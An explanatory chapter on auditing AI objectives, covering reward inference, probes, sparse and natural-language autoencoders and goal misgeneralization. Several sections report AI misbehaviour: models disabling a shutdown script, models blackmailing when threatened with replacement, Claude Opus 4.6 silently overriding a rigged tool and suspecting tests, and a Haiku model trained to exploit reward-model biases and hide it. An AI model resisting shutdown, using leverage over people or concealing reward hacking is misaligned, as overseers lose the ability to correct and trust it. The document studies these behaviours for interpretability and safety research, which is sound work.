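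Once an analyst has fixed the planner, the remaining uncertainty about the reward can be measured. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for language models trained to avoid toxic text. They collect pairs of completions to the same prompt, one (*o*⁺) from the trained model and one (*o*⁻) from the model before that training. An encoder turns each completion *o* into a list of numbers *φ*(*o*), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, *θ* · *φ*(*o*). Their assumed planner prefers the trained model's completion with probability

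*P*(*o*⁺ preferred to *o*⁻) = *σ*(*αθ* · [*φ*(*o*⁺) − *φ*(*o*⁻)])

where *σ* is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and *α* is a fixed positive constant. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over the weights *θ* instead of a single best guess. A wide distribution means that many reward functions fit the data.

Bou and colleagues fed in the pairs in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. When they trained a fresh model on the average reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing off-topic, repetitive or unfinished text. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real training reward did, without degrading the text in this way. In a separate comparison, single-round inference predicted preferences about as accurately as the five-round procedure, but its distribution was far wider, so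 accuracy on familiar data did not reveal how much ambiguity remained.

The distribution covers only the uncertainty that the set-up allows for. Replacing *θ* with −*θ* and *α* with −*α* leaves the formula unchanged, so a model that seeks toxicity and always fails would explain the data equally well. Bou and colleagues exclude that reading by assuming that *α* is positive, because no amount of data could exclude it. The assumption is sensible because they knew what the model had been trained for, but it would be harder to justify in an audit of a model suspected of hiding its aims. The pairs also measure only what one round of training changed, which may be a small part of what the model selects for.

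### Shutdown resistance: a dispute about a real model

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through maths problems when they received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown script, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

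Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were trying to finish the maths. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down, so even saving its answers first counted as resistance:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
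| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

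The last row is the most informative. A model whose objectives include its own survival has as much reason to resist after the maths as during it, whereas a model whose only objective is to finish the maths has no reason to resist afterwards. The warning about being wiped tests the same distinction by raising the stakes for survival without changing the task. Neither result supports a strong survival drive, but the model could still have a weak one that clear instructions override.

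In Palisade's own later tests, clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance to shutdown in every model. The DeepMind team also found Palisade's wording less effective when they tried it in their own environment. Palisade nevertheless agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and said it had never claimed otherwise. There was still disagreement about how reassuring this was. The problem looks manageable if developers can reliably tell a model which instruction comes first. But if almost any task gives a capable model a reason to avoid shutdown, developers may have to anticipate every form that avoidance could take.

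The self-preservation reading could still be kept by changing the planner, for example by supposing that the model wants to survive but complies whenever it suspects a test. Gemini's written reasoning did express this suspicion in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, where it questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. But Gemini resisted shutdown in those runs, which suggests a mistaken belief about the task at least as much as a wish to survive. The revised claim is worth considering only if it predicts something new, such as resistance in a setting that the model takes to be real.

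These results also do not carry over to every case of apparent self-preservation. In a separate Anthropic experiment, most of the models tested used blackmail when threatened with replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and their successor supposedly had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Ambiguity about which instruction takes priority cannot explain this behaviour as easily.

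### Writing a claim that can fail

An analyst can put a claim about an objective into a form that others can test by filling in the blanks:

*When choosing between [options] in [situations], the model favours [objective], and acts on it with [planner, including its discount and known errors]. The main rival is [another objective and planner]. They predict different results if [observation or intervention].*

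The rival needs its own planner, or it will be too easy to rule out. If nothing can fill the last blank, the analyst should report both claims and name the assumption that favours one of them.

| Part of the claim | Corridor agent | Gemini in the shutdown test |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Go on from B, wait or turn back | Make the request that triggers shutdown, or do something else |
| Objective | Reach C | Finish the assigned maths |
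| Planner | Maximises total reward with a discount of 0.9 | Follows instructions, but guesses which comes first when they conflict |
| Rival | Wants B and dislikes C, with the same planner | Wants to keep running, and resists shutdown whenever it can |
| Separating observation | Let the agent wait at B: the rival stays there | Order the shutdown after the maths: the rival still resists |
| Result | The agent goes on to C | The model complied in all 1,000 runs |

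## Check the names given to internal parts

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs flattering names, such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and McDermott thought the person most misled would be the researcher himself. He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

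McDermott also objected to programs that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). *Truly Part of You* quotes his suggestion to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, then replaces every name to get G1071(G1072, G1073), which could be about happiness, hamburgers or apples.

An analyst examining a trained network is in a somewhat better position than McDermott's programmers, who could name a loop before it did anything, because the analyst has some evidence of what a part does before naming it. But a word such as "goal" or "deception" implies far more than that evidence usually supports. The name is a hypothesis about what the part does, and it needs to be tested.

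### What the full algorithm leaves open

An analyst can have one of three levels of access to a system. With black-box access, the analyst can run the system on any input and record the output. With white-box access, the analyst can also follow the algorithm step by step, as in a debugger, but every variable and module has a random string for a name. With structured white-box access, the analyst also knows what the modules mean, for instance that one holds beliefs and another holds preferences.

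Complete access at one level in principle gives complete knowledge of that level, but working out the next level up is difficult. Anyone with a network's weights already has white-box access, and interpretability researchers are trying to get from there to structured access.

Suppose information from the world flows into two modules, and both feed a third module that picks an action. An analyst labels the first two "beliefs" and "preferences" and the third "action selector". If the analyst swaps "beliefs" and "preferences", the arrows in the diagram stay the same, so the analyst can't tell from the wiring which labelling is right. The wiring also doesn't determine where one module ends and the next begins. The analyst could shrink beliefs and preferences until they only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This is much like Mindermann and Armstrong's planner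 that ignores its reward.

To choose between the labellings, the analyst has to make assumptions about what "beliefs" and "preferences" mean. One plausible assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If one module in a delivery robot changes with every camera frame and the other has not changed for a month, the first probably holds the beliefs. But this rule could mislabel a household robot that has a strong preference for charging every evening and none by morning, while its floor plan never changes. The rule would label the floor plan "preferences". Each further assumption rules out more labellings, but the analyst should state these assumptions because none of them comes from the diagram.

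Some people think we could instead isolate a model's preferences by looking for a short description of the model. Programs built from reusable modules are shorter than programs full of copied code, and marking where a module ends adds little length. In ice hockey, for example, the teams change ends for the second period. A description that records which net a team attacks separately from how the team plays needs only one change at that point. A short description should therefore isolate preferences even if we don't require it to.

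However, the division that makes a program shortest may not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. That second division may look natural to people only because they already have a theory of mind. The two might coincide, but that is an empirical question. Even if they do, a short description wouldn't resolve the swap in the hockey example. It would isolate the part that changes between periods, but that part could be either the net the players want to hit or the net they believe counts for their side.

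### A field called "safety"

The following program chooses which of two pages, A and B, a website features at the top:

```
safety = {"A": 0, "B": 0}
def review(page):
    safety[page] += 1
def safest():
    choice = "A"
    if safety["B"] > safety["A"]:
        choice = "B"
    return choice
on_click(review)
show(safest)
```

The last two lines connect the program to the browser. `on_click` runs a function on a page's letter whenever a visitor clicks a link to that page, and `show` displays the page that a function returns. Someone skimming the names would conclude that reviews raise a page's safety score and that the site features the safest page.

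Here is the same program with its five chosen names replaced:

```
v1 = {"A": 0, "B": 0}
def v2(v3):
    v1[v3] += 1
def v4():
    v5 = "A"
    if v1["B"] > v1["A"]:
        v5 = "B"
    return v5
on_click(v2)
show(v4)
```

To find out what `v1` is, a reader has to trace where the program sets and reads it. It starts at zero on line 1 and goes up by one on line 3, which runs only when line 9 responds to a click, so `v1` counts clicks. The program reads it on line 6 to choose the page with the higher count. The site therefore features the more popular page, regardless of safety.

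The trace ends at `on_click` and `show`, which are also names. A reader could check them by clicking a link and watching the count rise, but would also need to see the page. If the link were a button reading "I have checked this page and it is safe", the field's original name would be reasonable. Even in ten lines of code, a variable's meaning depends partly on what it connects to outside the program.

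### Names from the strongest examples

A network's units don't come with names, so analysts usually name them from the inputs that activate them most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* shows how this method can mislead, using a neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with dates and reported events such as a stadium plan and an air battle. In novels, they described people pulling out objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

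The researchers then checked how common this was. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether each set had strongly activated something or was a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

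Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. The clear patterns found for random directions are more troubling, because nobody thinks a randomly chosen direction is one of the network's working parts. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents anything.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, and therefore similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset may have nothing in common with those in another.

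Researchers mostly label the features from sparse autoencoders with a standard automated method, which scores a label by how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a label can score well by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the feature tracks, a limitation the method's inventors acknowledged. In a maze where every door is red, for example, "doors" and "red things" would get the same score.

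### Labels that fit the activations but not the effects

A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but give the wrong idea of what the feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reviews several earlier findings of this kind. In one, even high-confidence explanations of neurons had little causal support. In another, features that scored well on matching their inputs rarely scored well on their effect on outputs.

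One example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Based on the examples that activated it most strongly, it was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I have no feelings". When asked about its identity, the unaltered model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. If the label were right, adding more of the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but a large enough addition reduced the rate to zero. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

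The additions were large, roughly a third and two thirds of the average length of the activation vector, and interventions of that size can break a model. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner results. Subtracting it removed the disclaimers, as one would expect from its label, but it also made the model speak as a collective "we", which the label gave no reason to expect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for other coherent switches and found none. They attribute this to the text having already degenerated at the strengths that changed its style. So the experiments show that this kind of mislabelling happens, but not how often.

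In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured the gap between features' activations and their effects more widely, though for statistical associations rather than written labels. They deleted individual features in four combinations of language model and autoencoder and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely. A simple probe, fitted to how each feature's activation varied with that likelihood, predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17–35% of the cases where the likelihood changed. Gradients with respect to the activations predicted it correctly in 91–97% of those cases.

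The rate could fall below half without the probes being systematically backwards, because they read only the last position in the prompt and so predict no change for a feature that was active only earlier. Still, someone who labels a feature from its top examples relies, like these probes, on when the feature is active, and has no better basis for predicting what removing it will do.

### Letting a model write the description

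Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. In a natural language autoencoder, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, two adapted copies of the target model work together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original vector. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance between them:

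‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The fraction of variance explained measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation, so a score of 0.7 means the first error is 30% of the second. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense when used as verbalizers because they had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries, which raised the score to about 0.3–0.4. In the main phase of training, the verbalizer describes new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers them more accurately. The reconstructor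 learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it first learned.

The squared distance rewards the reconstructor for finding the right vector. It doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Šekrst and Geld build their criticism on this point. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry" to locate the activation. Replacing the rest with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only by moving the reconstructed vector.

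As with the swapped labels on the diagram, a verbalizer could always write "seeking" where "avoiding" was right, and the reverse. The reconstructor would learn the swapped meanings, and the reconstruction error would stay the same. Only the initial summaries and the style penalty discourage this, and Claude guessed those summaries from the text, so they are not established facts about the model's internals.

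Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the words rather than on tricks of phrasing. These tests would not catch a consistent swap of one word for another, because if "seeking" were the wrong word, its French translation would be wrong in the same way.

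### Invented details

The descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. In one description for a passage on Korean historical records, for example, there was a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

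The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think it isn't a check on truth at all. A false but related claim still points to roughly the right region of the activation space, so it partly helps the reconstruction.

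Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but claims about what the model believes, wants or plans are harder to check, and none of these measurements covers them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

### How the Claude Opus 4.6 audit confirmed its findings

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how well that advice can work. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt contained any plausible cue, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, in five languages, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly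 mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. That reading seems sensible, though the word "deception" alone could support either interpretation.

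The most important finding, and the hardest to confirm, was that on many safety and capability tests, descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test even when it didn't write that it did. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions showed this suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. Adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested raised or lowered the rate, as expected.

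These results show that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this might be the artificial wording of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and that calling it the model's belief goes further than the evidence. A model can represent that a prompt looks like an exam question without concluding anything about who is watching.

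Editing a description can test its wording more directly. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that editing a stored instruction, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could have had the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

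### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. Haiku's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviors.

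Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The better name made the difference in this case, because the natural language autoencoder helped investigators see what the habits had in common but did not help them find significantly more habits.

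The success depended on some favourable choices. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. When investigators could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

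### Testing a name

An analyst can begin by replacing the feature's name with a neutral label. "The deception feature was active before the answer, so the model was lying" becomes "F12 was active before the answer", which does not show that the model was lying unless the analyst adds evidence about F12. In written descriptions, the analyst can remove verbs such as "wants", "believes" and "plans", because the claims they express are not tested by reconstruction.

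The next step is to have other people label the part without knowing its original name or what the analyst hopes to find. They should also label some random sets of examples, as the BERT annotators did, to show how often people see patterns where there are none. If one person writes "doors" and another writes "red things", the examples are not enough to name the part. Agreement is some evidence for a name, but it may only mean that everyone saw the same unrepresentative examples.

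The label then has to predict the feature's activations on new inputs, preferably from a different source. These should include similar inputs for which competing labels predict different activations. If a feature labelled "doors" might instead respond to red things, the analyst should test it on blue doors and red keys. The analyst should also try inputs that activate the feature weakly, since a label that fits the ten strongest examples may not fit the other thousand.

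Finally, the analyst can trace the part, as in the web page program, by changing one property of the input at a time to find what sets it, and following its connections towards the output to find what reads it. This is slow in a large network. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers draw attribution graphs for a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and that the graphs take a great deal of human effort for every prompt. An analyst can therefore trace only a few parts, and should choose the ones whose names the conclusion depends on.

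## Check that the model uses what it represents

A part of a network can have exactly the right name and still make no difference to what the model chooses. In the maze with red doors, such a red herring could be a number *d* for the side the door is on, alongside a number *r* for the side the nearest red object is on, each −1 for left and +1 for right. The next layer computes

turn = 0 × *d* + 1 × *r*

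and the agent goes right if the result is positive. A probe can read the door's side from *d* without a single mistake, but because of the zero, someone could delete *d* and the agent would still take the same turns. The training mazes hide this, because *d* always equals *r* in them.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the general case. A layer's activations may have two parts, one of which accurately models some aspect of the world, while the rest of the network uses only the other. They think this could easily be a problem in practice, because real layers have so many dimensions that even a linear probe can probably find some combination of activations that matches some simple fact.

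### What a probe measures

If *X* is the input to a network, *C* is a fact about that input and *A* is the activations in some layer, then

*I*(*C*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because the network computes *A* from *X* alone, and a calculation can lose information about *C* but has no other source from which to add any. Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in any of 16 squares of a maze. A picture of the maze shows which square it is, which is worth 4 bits. A layer that confuses each square with one neighbour keeps 3 bits. No layer can hold 5.

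A hidden layer never holds more information about the cheese than the raw pixels do, so finding that information in a layer does not show that the cheese is the model's objective.

Probes can nevertheless score higher on later layers, because they measure how accessible the information is. Suppose the maze has two lights, each equally likely to be on or off, and the probe has to detect whether exactly one is on. A linear probe that reads the two lights directly can get at most three of the four combinations right. If some layer has a unit that is active only when exactly one light is on, the same kind of probe gets all four right. The lights and the layer both carry 1 bit of information about whether exactly one light is on, but the layer has put it into a form that a linear probe can use.

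Li and colleagues therefore propose running the same kind of probe on the input. If it succeeds there too, the network's activations may contain the fact only because the input did. Even simple counts of which words appear near each other roughly encode, in linear form, facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Finding such facts in a language model's activations doesn't show that the model did anything sophisticated to get them.

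If a fact is easily accessible inside a model, that is still some evidence that the model uses it. When training has put a fact into a convenient form, some later calculation probably uses it. But that calculation may not be the one that selects actions, and the convenient form may be a by-product of something else.

### Looking for cheese in a maze network

Researchers used networks that steer a mouse through mazes to test how much probes can reveal about a network's objective. The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games for testing agents, and range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The network sees a picture of the whole maze, so it can head for its target without exploring.

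They compared three networks with the same architecture. One had learned to reach cheese, another had learned to reach the top-right corner, and the third was untrained, with random weights. The two trained networks came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can come to prefer the top-right corner if the cheese is always there during training. When the cheese was moved afterwards, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

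The main probe was a linear one that used the activations at one position in a layer's map of the maze to predict whether the cheese was there. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers expected the cheese's location to stay decodable until late in the network's calculation if the network used it to select paths, and to become less decodable otherwise. In the middle and later layers, the probes did score higher on the cheese network than on the other two.

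They then put a red gem in the mazes as well as cheese. In the cheese network's middle and later layers, the probes could find the cheese and the mouse but did much worse on the gem, which they found about as well in the untrained network. Part of the difference could be that the gem is harder to pick out in the picture. But the mouse was harder still, and the probes found it well in the later layers, so visibility alone doesn't explain the result.

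The untrained network also scored above 0.5 for the cheese. Its random layers scramble the picture but roughly preserve where things are, and shortcut connections carry earlier activations past some of the layers. An analyst who saw only that score might have correctly reported that the network represents cheese, but that would not show what the network selects for, since it had never learned to select anything.

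The experiment supports only the conclusion that learning to reach cheese makes the cheese's location easier to read in the later layers, and that the same is not true of an irrelevant object. It doesn't show that the cheese is the objective. The mouse's own location was accessible too, and that isn't its objective, but something it needs to know to get anywhere. Everything the network needs for its task gets a high score, including the target.

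The researchers wanted to search only the part of the network that selects actions, but they had no method for finding it. They assumed it was in the middle or later layers, because the early ones mostly process the picture. Their method could not distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. It also failed completely on the corner network, because all the networks represented the top-right corner's location. They called the work exploratory, and they withdrew an initial claim that probe scores stand in for mutual information after a reader pointed out the data-processing inequality. Better evidence on cheese comes from experiments that altered the activations tracking it, which the next section covers with other interventions.

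### CoinRun: a coin the agent runs past

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The coin is the only source of reward, so the obvious guess is that a skilled agent's objective is to reach the coin.

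The network's internals seemed to confirm this. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that fails about 1 in 200 levels. From a single image, the network computes probabilities for the next move and a value estimate, which is a forecast of discounted future reward. The paper found features in one of the middle layers that respond to coins, saws and enemies. It then used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. The shares add up to the actual output minus the output with all those activations set to zero. Coins usually had a positive share of the value estimate and enemies a negative one. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

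Langosco and colleagues tested this more directly by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin always at the right end of the level, then placed it at random reachable points. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and got the same result.

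The agents still collected many coins, simply because the coins were in their path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck, rather than any attraction to coins. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so they may be weakly attracted to it, but that attraction clearly doesn't decide where they go.

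The attribution study and the moved-coin study used different networks and slightly different versions of the game:

| | Hilton and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun | Procgen version |
| Training | About 2 billion steps, with newly generated levels | 200 million steps on 100,000 levels |
| Coin during training | Right end | Right end, next to a wall |
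| What raises the value estimate | Coins, among other things, in ordinary levels | The end of the level, with or without a coin |
| Behaviour when the coin is elsewhere | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |

The bottom-left entry comes from a test in which the researchers who moved the coin ran the attribution study's published network in their modified levels. This network also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The modified levels used the Procgen version of the game, so they differed from the network's training levels in more than the coin's position. Still, the network ran past coins even though it had a coin feature and coins contributed positively to its value estimate.

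Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. The total is the same in every training level, so training does little to favor one division over the other. The training data therefore don't determine the coin's share that an analyst reads off.

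### Why the value estimate is a poor guide to the objective

If the value estimate shared the policy's mistake, an analyst could find out what the agent is pursuing by looking for whatever raises the estimate. Langosco and colleagues checked in two ways whether it does. They first compared the estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

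They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually was during training. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had chosen its moves to raise the value estimate, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. So the value estimate had generalised to "reach the wall" and the policy to "move right", and neither to "get the coin".

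The two can differ because the value estimate is not used to choose moves. Both teams trained with proximal policy optimisation, which makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the value estimate predicted. The estimate is not used after training. The last layer of Hilton and colleagues' network has nine units for the possible moves and one for the value estimate, so deleting the value unit would not change any move.

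The value estimate predicts future reward, and accurate predictions don't show what the policy pursues. The estimate is especially easy to mistake for the model's objective because it is called "value", rises for things that look desirable, and is usually accurate in training. Even if it had correctly learned to track the coin, the policy could still have run to the right.

Other designs, such as chess engines and agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value, do use their value estimates to select actions. In these systems, the estimates are a reasonable place to look for the objective, although the problems with shaped rewards still apply. An analyst can usually tell which kind of system it is by checking whether the architecture uses the estimate to select actions.

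### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the activations it is given. A powerful enough probe can memorise the right answers from almost any activations that distinguish the inputs.

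Their remedy is a control task, in which the analyst replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. For instance, if the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control might assign "table" to verbs and "run" to adjectives, and keep those assignments fixed throughout the text. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to learn them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

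selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at predicting parts of speech, and more selective. The networks were more accurate at the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words, and could be redesigned to be more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual method of keeping such probes from memorising, often didn't help.

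The gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels can be surprisingly small. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its score of about 94% on the real ones. Someone who saw only the real score would not have known how well the probe could do with meaningless labels.

The same paper disputes what the control shows, because other tests suggested that this probe was the most selective of those compared. It also questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. This objection has some merit when each word has a fixed label, since activations that identify the word also narrow down its label. A low selectivity score is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely by itself, without using information already in the activations.

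More recent controls target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves whatever position alone can predict. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

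High selectivity still says nothing about use. In the two-number example above, a probe for *d* would pass any of these controls.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders need baselines too, because they can produce sensible-looking features from a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. They then used automated methods to label 100 features per autoencoder and score the labels.

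For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a further control that replaced every word's input with fresh noise, so the method can give a bad score. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess also found clear differences, so the problem depends on the setting.

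The likely explanation is that language already has plenty of structure before a network processes it. A random network still gives the word "Tuesday" a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it, and the label "Tuesday" will score well. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks that the standard scores did not capture. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts.

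Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the directions in its dictionary at random. In a more lenient version, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. On real language models, the restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on the usual tests:

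| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Labels that predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

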